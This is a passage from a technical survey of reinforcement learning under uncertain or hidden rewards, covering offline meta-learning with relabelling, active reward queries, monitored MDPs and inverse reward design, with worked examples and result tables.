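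With relabelling, the agent searched along the semicircle in its first episode and went directly to the goal in its second, even though the logs came mostly from robots heading for goals they already knew. It also outperformed PEARL, which trained online and so was not affected by the gaps in the logs.

Relabelling can change the rewards along a recorded path, but it can't add paths that nobody recorded. Dorfman and colleagues measured this on the ant task by varying where the logged robots started:

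| Starting positions in the logs | Average return, BOReL | Average return, BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| The same region without the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

CQL, a standard method for learning cautiously from logged data, raised the averages by 4 to 14 points, while varied starting positions raised them by about 70.

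BOReL chooses the tasks for relabelling at random. In *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021) choose them by how well the agent would perform in a task after adapting to the relabelled trajectory. In their example, a robot hovers over a spot that carries a heavy penalty in only one of four tasks. The trajectory's return is −58 under that task and −20 under each of the others, so a method that selects for high returns would not relabel it for that task. But the penalty reveals which task it is, and the expected result after adaptation is best for that task, at −756, compared with −931 or worse for the rest. Wan and colleagues developed the method for agents that collect their own data. The same principle would apply to logs, because relabelling a failed trajectory can add more information than relabelling another successful one.

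### SMAC: more experience without rewards

An encoder that has learned to use rewards may still work poorly on data the agent collects itself. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm trained on smooth movements recorded by a human operator. The trained arm moves jerkily when it explores. It may still be able to explore, but the encoder has never processed such movements, so it produces task variables that the policy has not learned to use. In a task where an ant had to run in an unknown direction, the same policy improved when it adapted to logged data and got worse when it adapted to data it had collected itself.

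Their method, SMAC, lets the agent practise further without anyone providing rewards. It starts from logs that do contain rewards, and uses them to train an encoder, a policy, a value function and a reward decoder, with z as the task variable. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Draw z from the prior and record a new trajectory, without rewards.
2. Pick a training task, take a piece of its original log, and use the encoder to infer a z for that task.
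3. Use the decoder to label every step of the new trajectory with the reward it predicts for this z.
4. Add the labelled trajectory to the training data and update the policy and the value function.

The encoder and decoder stay frozen during this phase of meta-training because there are no true rewards to correct them. When the agent later faces a test task, it still receives true rewards for a few trials and uses them to infer the task.

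The extra interaction improves the policy, which learns to act on the task variables that its own exploration produces and experiences new states. But it cannot teach the agent anything new about any task's true reward, because SMAC computes each generated label from the new state and action using networks trained on the old logs. With a factorised prior, a million unlabelled trips into room A would leave the belief about its reward unchanged. Only real labels could change that belief, and they may be hard to obtain.

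### Results and comparisons

Pong and colleagues tested SMAC on five simulated walking and running problems and on a robot arm that had to push buttons, open drawers or lift objects. They deliberately used poor logs. The arm's logs came from a script that performed a randomly chosen action, often not the one the task rewarded, and succeeded only 46% of the time.

After training on the logs alone, SMAC did better on four of the six problems than both BOReL and MACAW, an earlier offline method that adapts by updating network weights. After the phase without rewards, it beat BOReL on all six and MACAW on five. On every problem, it also came close to an "oracle", a version of PEARL that trained online with true rewards. A baseline that only imitated the logged actions did much worse than SMAC.

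The comparison with BOReL and MACAW is uneven because neither can use unlabelled experience and both had only the logs. Both were also designed for far more data. On the running task with a variable target speed, Pong and colleagues used 240,000 logged transitions, while BOReL's original experiment used 400 million and relabelled them with the true reward functions. The comparison with the oracle is more informative because it shows that true rewards during the extra practice would have added little on these problems.

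Another experiment on the robot arm helps explain why. Pong and colleagues increased the number of possible behaviours from three to eight and let the agent practise without rewards in either the training or the test environments. Only practice in the test environments improved its results on test tasks, bringing it close to an oracle that received true rewards there. This practice gave the agent the experience of new object positions that it had lacked.

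### Do generated rewards repeat the decoder's mistakes?

The new trajectories reach states absent from the logs, where the decoder's predictions may be wrong. Suppose the corridor has a side room that no logged robot entered, and the decoder wrongly predicts a reward of 1 there. Every visit then gets a label of 1, so the policy learns to go there more often. The additional visits get the same wrong label, so nothing in the loop can expose the error.

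Pong and colleagues hypothesize in reply that predicting rewards in new situations is easier than acting well in them. A reward often depends on a simple feature, such as speed or whether a drawer is open, while a good policy requires a long series of suitable movements. They also point out that SMAC infers the task variable z for its labels from logged data, so the decoder faces unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar values of z.

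SMAC's results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not test it directly. On the robot arm, where the reward is −1 or 0, the decoder's loss was about 0.2 on training tasks and 0.25 on test tasks. Pong and colleagues conclude that the decoder does not have to be very accurate. If these figures are mean squared errors, 0.25 is poor, since a decoder that always predicted −0.5 would have the same error. In that case, the policy's success is weak evidence that reward prediction generalises well.

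Pong and colleagues suggest another reason why performance did not fall as generated labels came to outnumber real ones. A meta-learner is supposed to adapt to any task, so a wrongly labelled trajectory is still valid practice for some other task. This helps if the agent learns the general skill of following whatever rewards it observes, but not if it learns to associate the z for "drawer" with the wrong movement, because the encoder will produce the same z from real rewards at test time. They accept that performance could drop, particularly if the decoder fits the logs badly.

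### IDAQ: when success in the logs is misleading

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different mismatch, called transition-reward distribution shift. The same action, taken with the same belief, can have different outcomes in the logs and in a new task. In the paper's example there are v tasks and v actions, and each action earns a reward of 1 in exactly one task. The logs come from experts, so every logged action earns 1. An agent that doesn't yet know its task earns 1 with probability 1/v. With ten tasks and ten attempts, a policy evaluated on the logs appears to earn 10, while the best possible average in a new task is 5.5.

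They describe this shift and MDP ambiguity as "orthogonal" challenges, and the corridor shows how each can occur alone. Suppose the logged robots entered the wrong room on one trip in ten. The logs then include failures in both rooms, so the tasks can be told apart with enough data. But 90% of the logged visits to room A earn a reward, compared with 50% for a new robot, so the shift remains. If every logged robot stayed in the corridor instead, the tasks are impossible to tell apart, but a new robot that also stays there receives exactly the rewards in the logs, so there is no shift. Jerky movement is a third problem, because it changes which histories the encoder sees, even if each action has the same outcomes as before.

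Wang and colleagues respond by trusting the logs over the new experience. Their method, IDAQ, samples a guess about the task, acts on it for an episode, and updates its belief only if the episode resembles the training data. It needs no known reward functions and no extra practice. The version that worked best treats episodes with high returns as familiar and ignores the rest. They also tried judging resemblance by how much several learned models disagreed, but models trained only on successes can all wrongly predict a reward of 1.

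Ignoring failures discards evidence that a Bayesian agent would use. In the 100-room example, a robot that forgot its failures and kept guessing at random would need about 100 attempts on average, twice as many as one that ruled out each empty room. An agent whose encoder has not learned to interpret a reward of 0 wastes attempts in the same way.

On a scale where 1 is an expert's return, IDAQ averaged 0.73 across the 50 sets of tasks in Meta-World ML1. FOCAL, the method IDAQ builds on, scored 0.53 when it used all of its new experience. BOReL scored 0.04 without access to the true reward functions, and so without relabelling. That result shows how much BOReL depends on known rewards, but it does not separate the effect of ambiguity from that of the shift. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the logs come from random behaviour, many familiar episodes have low returns, and IDAQ's filter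 makes the agent wrongly ignore them.

### Work from 2026

Several recent methods try to stop the encoder from relying on which policy collected the data. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a task representation can capture correlations that come from the logging policies and fail on new tasks, and that sparse rewards make this worse. The corridor encoder's reliance on the first step is an example.

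Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, criticise contrastive methods, which train the encoder to give similar representations to data from the same task and different ones to data from different tasks. Such an encoder can separate the tasks and still miss how their dynamics differ. Nakhaei and colleagues instead train the encoder to predict its own representations several steps ahead, which improved results on new tasks in three families of simulated robot problems. The encoder then represents transitions better, but the corridor robot would still not learn what a 0 in room A means if the logs contain no such event.

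Another approach gives the agent evidence before it acts. In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each training task and each new task comes with a description. The agent can start without example trajectories and refine its task variable from the states and rewards it observes. A description such as "the goal is in room A" would let the corridor robot choose correctly on its first trip, even if it had learned only from the two expert logs. But if the description were wrong, the robot would again find an empty room, which it had not been trained to interpret.

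## Rewards seen only at a cost or through a monitor

An agent that practises without reward labels, like the one in SMAC, can get better at its tasks but learns nothing new about their rewards. Sometimes it can buy the missing labels. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. The treatment works or fails whether or not a doctor checks. In active reinforcement learning, the agent likewise sees the next state and earns a reward at every step, but it sees the reward only if it pays a query cost, c. In a monitored MDP, a more general model from 2024, seeing a reward may require a series of actions or depend on chance, and some rewards may never be visible.

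### The query as an action

Schulze and Evans turn the problem into a BAMDP by giving the agent two versions of every action, one with a query and one without. If the agent does not query, it receives the blank symbol ⊥ instead of the reward. The blank appears whatever θ is, so it leaves the belief about reward unchanged. The agent sees the next state either way and uses it to update its belief about transitions.

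Let b_θ and b_η be the two beliefs before the step, b_θ′ and b_η′ the updated ones, and r̄ the expected reward of the action. The two versions of the action then have these values:

with a query: r̄ − c + γE[V(s′,b_θ′,b_η′)]

without a query: r̄ + γE[V(s′,b_θ,b_η′)]

The agent earns r̄ in both cases, so a query is worth its price only if γE[V(s′,b_θ′,b_η′) − V(s′,b_θ,b_η′)] is greater than c. (Under a correlated prior, the free transitions would change b_θ too, as the slips did in the building with the leaking pipe.)

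Some rewards are not worth observing if doing so has any cost, because knowing them cannot improve the agent's choices. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared at a 2016 workshop, gives the starting position in chess as an example. Every game begins there, so the state is unavoidable and learning its reward cannot help a player choose. The paper also points out that the best plan is sometimes to learn the transitions first, which has no observation cost, and then observe only the rewards that bear on a choice.

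### The largest price worth paying

Suppose a robot has ten runs. On each one it either uses a charger, which always gives 0.5, or delivers a sealed box, worth 1 if it contains a part and 0 if empty. An unknown fraction θ of the boxes contain a part, and the robot starts with a Beta(1,1) belief about θ. It gets credit for every full box, but it finds out what was inside only if it pays an inspector a fee c. Later rewards count as much as early ones.

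A robot that never pays can expect a total of 5, whatever it chooses. Now suppose it delivers a box on the first run and pays for the inspection. Half the time the box is full, the mean of θ rises to 2/3, and the robot delivers boxes from then on. Otherwise the mean falls to 1/3 and the robot uses the charger. Each of the nine later runs is worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12 on average, so the expected total is

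0.5 − c + 9 × 7/12 = 5.75 − c

The inspection is therefore worth up to 0.75. A plan with several inspections cannot justify a higher price, because after the first one, even learning θ exactly would add only 1/24 to each remaining run, or 0.375 over nine runs. By the same argument, the limit for n runs is (n−1)/12, which is about 0.08 for two runs and 8.25 for 100.

If the first box was full, a second inspection is still worthwhile when c is below about 0.09, because two empty boxes in a row would lower the mean of θ to 2/5 and make the charger the better choice. An agent that looks only one inspection ahead would value the second inspection at zero, because the next result moves the mean to 3/4 or 1/2, and neither makes the charger strictly better. Krueger and colleagues warn that one-step rules stop querying too early for this reason.

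They also show that in a bandit, a problem with one state and several options called arms, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. This is because an agent that doesn't query at one step has the same information at the next step and less time to use it.

A fixed query cost c for each observed reward also increases worst-case regret. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses Δ, so the test loses about 1/Δ in total. With the query cost, it loses about c/Δ². An agent that skips the test risks losing Δ on each of n steps. The worst case is the Δ at which the losses from testing and skipping are about equal. Regret there is of order √n for ordinary bandits and n^(2/3) for active ones, rates that Krueger and colleagues take from earlier theory. Over a million steps, these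 are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Why posterior sampling never pays

PSRL plans as if its sampled MDP were the true one, so it treats a query as subtracting c from the reward and providing no new information. It therefore never queries, however small c is and however many runs remain.

In the search of 100 rooms, PSRL never pressed the button that lit a lamp over the goal, but it still learned something each time it entered a room. When rewards are unseen, it learns nothing about θ. A box robot using PSRL would draw θ from the same flat belief on every run, deliver a box whenever the draw was above 0.5, and earn 0.5 per run on average. A robot that knew θ would average 0.625, so PSRL's Bayesian regret grows by 0.125 on every run. If an inspection reduces the reward by 0.5, the expected total over 100 runs is 57.75 for a robot that inspects once, on the first run, and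 50 for one using PSRL.

The posterior-sampling identity still holds here. What fails is the step after it, in which the reward error shrinks as data accumulate.

Schulze and Evans find the same fault in optimistic algorithms, which add bonuses to uncertain rewards and then plan as though the resulting MDP were known. Methods that learn action values by trial and error do no better. The long-run value of an action with a query is always c lower than the value of the same action without one, so the agent learns to stop querying before it has learned which action is best.

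### Rules for deciding when to query

Krueger and colleagues use PSRL to choose actions and add a separate rule for when to query the reward. The simplest rule is to query each state-action pair on its first N visits. To choose N, the agent can simulate several values in MDPs drawn from its posterior and keep the one that performs best. It can repeat this as the remaining time shrinks.

Another rule sets a different N for each pair:

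N(s,a) = k × episodes remaining × VOI(s,a)/c

Here VOI(s,a) is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that pair's reward, and a larger k makes the agent query more. If knowing a reward would add 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain, and both c and k are 1, the agent queries that pair 20 times. An unavoidable state has a VOI of zero.

The tests used known transitions and 4,096 episodes. In a Y-shaped problem with a long unavoidable stem, the value-of-information rules did better because they didn't query rewards on the stem. On a chain with its only reward at the far end, the simulation-based rules did better. At the higher query cost, never querying also did very well on the chain, probably because the prior was optimistic enough to send the agent in the right direction. Krueger and colleagues describe the experiments as limited.

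Schulze and Evans include the choice to query in the planning problem and use BAMCP, the tree search over beliefs, to solve it. BAMCP is guaranteed to plan optimally in the limit of infinitely many simulations, but in practice it hardly ever queried. A simulated query looks worthwhile only if the rest of the simulation uses the answer, and BAMCP finishes each simulation with a simple policy learned from the real rewards observed so far. Without queries the agent observes no rewards, so this policy has nothing to learn from and queries continue to look useless.

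Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets this policy learn during each simulation, so that a simulated query can improve later choices in the same simulation. It also averages several simulations before it expands a branch of the tree. In a two-armed test with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that queried three times and always pulled the better arm, when there were more than 15 trials. BAMCP did little better than random choice. With exactly 15 trials, BAMCP++ still wrongly estimated that querying was not worthwhile, even after 100,000 simulations.

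The next table gives average returns on larger problems. In Late Fork the agent chooses only at the last step, so only the rewards there are worth a query. In Early Fork it chooses at the start, so every later reward matters. The First-N rule queries the first N visits, while MCCH compares the likely cost of changing the agent's mind with what the agent stands to gain. Schulze and Evans attached both rules to an ordinary trial-and-error learner.

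| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs with 5 states and 3 actions | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ fell behind on the longest problem because it had the same number of simulations to cover a much larger tree. First-N did well partly because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of N suited every action.

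Recent work applies selective querying to larger systems. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks people for feedback after each episode, but only on the state-action pairs it is least certain about. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) makes selecting reward labels part of training language models. But uncertainty alone is an imperfect guide to which labels to request, because the least certain reward in Late Fork may be one that the agent cannot avoid.

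### Monitored MDPs

Active reinforcement learning assumes that a query always works and always costs the same. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop both assumptions. Their model has two linked parts:

- The environment has states, actions, transitions and rewards, as in any MDP.
- The monitor has its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. A monitor state might be the charge in a sensor's battery, and a monitor reward might be the price of running the sensor.

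The agent observes the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each. After every step, the monitor displays either a number in place of the environment reward or ⊥, which means that no reward is shown. The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of environment and monitor rewards, including the environment rewards it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has a single state and an "ask" action with a reward of −c.

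Parisi and colleagues illustrate the model with a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner would object if present, so the spill has a negative reward even though the robot sees ⊥. If the model treated the monitor as part of the environment, the robot might conclude that spills matter only when someone is watching. Keeping the monitor out of the reward function prevents this, since θ then describes the value of a clean floor and the monitor affects only the evidence about that value.

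Most of the algorithms assume the monitor is truthful, meaning it may hide a reward but never changes it. The stuck sensor in the corridor would violate this assumption.

In a monitored MDP, however, a blank may be evidence about θ, because whether the monitor shows the reward may depend on the reward. In active reinforcement learning a blank is never evidence, because only the agent's decision determines whether it appears. One monitor used in later experiments hides half of all positive and negative rewards but always shows a zero. If the corridor robot enters room A under this monitor and sees ⊥, the reward cannot have been zero, so the goal must be in room A. A Bayesian agent that knew how the monitor worked could learn as much from this blank as from a reward of 1. The algorithms below ignore such evidence because they update their reward estimates only when a number appears.

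### The button that optimism never presses

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end and does not know what either coin is worth. It can see a coin's reward only if it presses a button to switch monitoring on, which has a cost. The best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off, but the agent needs the monitor to discover this.

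An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It collects the left one because it is nearer, sees ⊥, and has no reason to lower its estimate, so it makes the same choice next time. It never presses the button, because doing so has a known penalty and no benefit in the optimistic plan.

More frequent rewards elsewhere may not help. Suppose every empty square now gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. The agent sees an informative reward on nearly every step, but both coins still have the same optimistic value, and collecting the left one ends the penalties sooner. If the prior treats the squares and the coins as independent, the agent can fully learn the part of θ that describes the squares from the penalties without changing its belief about the coins.

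PSRL can fail in the same way. If pressing the button is suboptimal in every MDP with positive posterior probability, no sampled plan includes it. PSRL does learn if rewards become visible by chance or along a route it would take anyway.

### Exploration driven by visit counts

Parisi and colleagues' remedy, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, uses visit counts rather than a posterior. The agent counts its visits to each combination of states and actions, across both the environment and the monitor, and takes the least-visited combination as its goal. If the logarithm of the elapsed time, divided by the goal's count, exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

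To navigate, the agent learns a separate value function for each possible goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent generates this reward itself, so the monitor cannot hide it. The optimistic agent would avoid pressing the button, but this agent treats it like any other combination with a low count.

The agent visits every combination infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero, so its policy converges to an optimal one. This guarantee requires that the monitor is truthful, that every state can be reached from every other, and that each reward is visible in some circumstance. It holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes. In small grid problems with five kinds of monitor and 100 runs of each test, the agent was the only one of six to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Hiding half of the non-zero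 rewards at random made the optimistic agent settle on worse policies.

This kind of exploration would ensure that a Bayesian agent keeps getting evidence about every part of θ that can be observed. If the prior did not rule out the true rewards, the posterior would concentrate on them. But the counts do not measure uncertainty about reward. The agent also has to visit every combination with monitoring off, where a blank may carry no information about θ, and it puts as much effort into visiting unavoidable states as those where it has a choice.

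### Rewards that can never be seen

The convergence proof fails if some reward is never visible. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a monitored MDP solvable if every environment reward is visible under some circumstances, and unsolvable otherwise. In an unsolvable case, MDPs that differ only in the hidden rewards produce exactly the same displays, so no amount of exploration can tell them apart. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a less strict definition, which they credit to the paper that introduced monitored MDPs. Under this definition, a problem is solvable if one policy is optimal for every reward function that fits the displays. A hidden reward in an unavoidable state then does not stop the agent from finding the best policy, even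 though part of θ stays uncertain.

For the unsolvable case, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assign the lowest possible value to every reward it can never see. The agent then looks for the best policy under that assumption, which they call minimax-optimal. Suppose one door leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. If the agent can never see the reward behind the second door, it takes the gold.

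Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, uses counts and confidence bounds. It works in three parts:

1. For rewards it has seen at least once, the agent adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N counts only the visits on which the monitor displayed the reward. Monitor rewards and transitions have separate bonuses with their own counts.
2. For rewards it has never seen, it assumes the minimum.
3. In some episodes it ignores the task and tries to make unseen rewards visible. After n failed attempts, its optimistic estimate of the chance of success is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets the level of confidence.

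Without the third part, the second would keep the agent away from rewards that are merely hard to see. With β = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one blank and 0.03 after 100. The agent can't be sure that a reward is invisible, but a reward that appeared 5% of the time would have only about a 0.6% chance of staying hidden for 100 attempts.

The separate bonuses behave much like the standard deviations of Bayesian posteriors, which also shrink roughly as 1/√N. The first bonus acts like the width of the belief about θ, and the transition bonus like the width of the belief about η. The third part adds an estimate of whether the monitor will ever show a given reward, which neither belief contains. A Bayesian agent could use a Beta belief for this estimate.

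The worst-case assumption is a rule for acting, not a belief. Suppose an unseen door leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and to −10 with probability 0.05. The average reward is 0.45, so a Bayesian agent would choose the door over gold worth 0.1, while the minimax agent would take the gold. The Bayesian choice is better if the prior is right, but the agent will never see a reward that could correct a wrong prior.

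Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With high probability, the agent is close to minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. This number is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. They also showed that essentially no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/ρ in a simpler bandit setting.

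One of their tests is a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several squares whose rewards are never shown. A button switches on the monitor, and the agent loses 0.2 per step while it is on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest and avoid the hidden squares, even when the monitor showed only 5% of the other rewards. Giving the agent a correct model of this unreliable monitor cut the number of steps it needed by about 30%. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting the hidden squares because its reward estimates there started out random and nothing it observed could correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic starting estimates would have fixed this in the long run. The hidden squares were in fact worth −10, so the test favoured pessimistic agents.

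The new algorithm did better than the old one on 43 of 48 benchmarks, which included solvable ones, and about equally well on the other five. The researchers tuned its bonuses by hand for each environment.

### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

Both algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, so seeing the reward for one pair doesn't help predict the reward for another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the counts with a neural network that predicts rewards. Their robot waters plants in a simulated room and receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one.

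In the first test, the robot can see the reward for its current action by taking a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it learned to water the plants and soon stopped checking the reward. A version that treated every unseen reward as zero never stopped checking, because any success it didn't check counted as zero in its training.

In the second test, the monitor covers only the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the monitor would display the same thing if watering plants on the right were harmful. The robot nevertheless watered the plants on both sides about equally well. The network treats similar plants alike, which works like a prior that a plant's reward does not depend on its side of the room.

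The same assumption fails in the third test, which adds cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot never sees that penalty, and it watered cacti about as often as plants even though they looked different. The network's average squared error was over two billion times as large in the unmonitored half as in the monitored half. The squared error on a cactus can hardly exceed 4, the result of predicting 1 when the true reward is −1. The ratio is so large mostly because the network fit the visible rewards almost perfectly, and that close fit did not reveal its mistake about cacti.

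To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten and improved the policy against the average of the worst five, or against the single worst. Averaging over all ten would approximate a Bayesian average over θ, while using only the worst of very many would approach the worst-case assumption of the 2025 algorithm.

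In this test the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also held unfamiliar kinds of plant. A policy trained on a single network watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than before. This caution depends on the networks' predictions differing for things they were not trained on. If all 500 networks had made the same wrong prediction about a new plant, even the lowest predicted reward would have favored watering it.

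## Inverse reward design: a designed reward as evidence

When an agent can never see some of its rewards, further evidence about them has to come from people. Often a person has already supplied some by writing the reward function that the agent is meant to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this function, the proxy reward, as an observation about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her function rewards reaching the target and penalises crossing grass. It has no penalty for lava, so a robot that comes across lava and takes the function literally drives straight through. With inverse reward design (IRD), the robot takes into account that Alice wrote the function for places without lava, so it doesn't treat the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

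### The designer's likelihood

IRD assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. Each path through the world has a list φ of feature counts, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Its true return is θ·φ, the sum of each count times its true weight. The designer has θ in mind but writes down proxy weights θ̃. She chooses weights that make the robot behave well in a training world M, which has states, actions and transitions but no reward.

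Let φ(θ̃,M) be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises θ̃ in M. The probability that the designer writes θ̃ is then

p(θ̃|θ,M) = exp(β θ·φ(θ̃,M)) / Z(θ,M)

The exponent is β times the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. Z is the sum of the numerator over every proxy the designer could have written, so the probabilities add up to one.

The number β sets how reliably the robot assumes the designer chooses the better proxy. Suppose the designer, Alice, can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and another that sends it across the grass, and the path is worth 1 more to her. With β = 0, she picks at random. She writes the better proxy with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 3. Now suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Alice prefers the path or the grass, by 1 in either case. After reading the proxy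 that leads to the path, it would be 73% sure that she prefers the path if β = 1, or 95% sure if β = 3.

If two candidate true rewards differ only in how they value lava, a training world without lava can't distinguish them. Every path there has a lava count of 0, so both candidates give the same return to every behaviour and the same likelihood to every proxy. The belief about lava therefore remains the same as in the prior. This holds even if Alice's function contains an explicit weight for lava, because any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training.

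### The normalising constant

Z is hard to compute because, for each candidate θ, the robot has to sum over all possible proxies and solve a planning problem for each one to find φ(θ̃,M). Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

The robot can't leave Z out, because Z depends on θ. Suppose one candidate reward adds 10 to the return of every path. Its numerator is then larger by a factor of e^(10β) whatever the designer wrote, so without Z the robot would favour this candidate for no good reason. Z grows by the same factor and cancels it.

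Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations:

- Sample-Z draws a finite set of proxies, plans with each one and sums over that set. Including the candidate true reward itself in the set improved the results.
- MaxEnt-Z sums exp(θ·φ) over the paths that the robot could take in the training world, instead of over proxies, and raises the total to the power β.

MaxEnt-Z turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot computes how it would behave in the training world under the proxy reward, then treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

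### Lavaland

To test IRD, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using IRD entered lava with how often a robot that took the proxy reward literally did.

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the literal robot may enter lava |
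|---|---|---|
| Side effect | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training never tested the proxy's weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw readings | 50 numbers per square, with no lava feature | A formula fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

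In the last two conditions, each terrain had its own random distribution of readings. The proxy reward assigned +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. For the raw-readings condition, the researchers fitted a linear formula to these values using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.

IRD supplies a belief about the reward but not a way to act on it. Maximising the average return would mean planning with the mean reward, which ignores how uncertain the lava weight is. The researchers instead drew several sets of weights from the posterior and had the robot judge each step by the worst of them. Taking the worst case for a whole path at once worked less well, because a single sample then had to supply the pessimistic weight for every terrain. They also measured rewards relative to the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, because a worst-case planner's choice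 can otherwise depend on the arbitrary zero points of the feature scales.

The IRD robot avoided lava better than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions. In the reward-hacking condition, it headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. The results with raw readings were similar, even though the robot had no lava feature. The three familiar terrains determine the reward in only a few of the 50 dimensions, so many sets of weights fit the training behaviour but assign different rewards to lava. The cautious planner avoids squares where the rewards differ in this way.

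The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The proxy was no longer a linear function of the readings, so IRD had to find linear weights that reproduced the training behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were. Caution also has a drawback in all four conditions, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

### Driving around the test world

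Suppose the robot drives onto a lava square and its software returns a reward of 0. This 0 is no evidence about what Alice wants, unlike the 0 in room A of the corridor, which proved that the goal was in room B. The robot already has her proxy reward function and could have computed the 0 without moving. Given the proxy and the square, the likelihood of that 0 is 1 whether or not she minds lava, so even a thousand visits would leave the posterior over θ unchanged. Similarly, when SMAC's agent labelled new trajectories with a decoder trained on old ones, the labels gave it no new evidence about the reward.

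The robot does learn where the lava is and how it affects movement, which is part of its belief about transitions. If lava melts its wheels, the robot will learn to drive around it, because otherwise it would never reach the target. But if crossing the lava did the robot no harm and only upset Alice, the robot could not discover her objection by driving.

### When facts about the training world matter

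IRD assumes that the robot knows the training world M exactly. If the robot is uncertain about M, learning more about it can change what the proxy implies about θ.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that Alice dislikes lava and, independently, 0.5 that the training world contained lava. Her reward function does not include lava. If she dislikes lava and the training world contained it, she would have left it out with probability only 0.1. In every other case, she would certainly have left it out.

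| Alice dislikes lava | Lava in training | Prior probability | Likelihood of no mention | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 1 | 0.32 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.32 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 1 | 0.32 |

After reading the function, the robot lowers its probability that Alice dislikes lava from 0.50 to 0.35. If it then learns that the training world had no lava, the probability returns to 0.50, because Alice had no reason to mention lava. If it learns instead that lava was present, the probability drops to 0.09.

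Before reading Alice's reward function, the robot would have learned nothing about her tastes from a map of the training world. The function links her tastes to the contents of that world because its likelihood depends on both. The probability that lava was present in training also falls to 0.35, but the two beliefs are no longer independent. If they were, the top row of the table would have a posterior probability of about 0.13 instead of 0.03.

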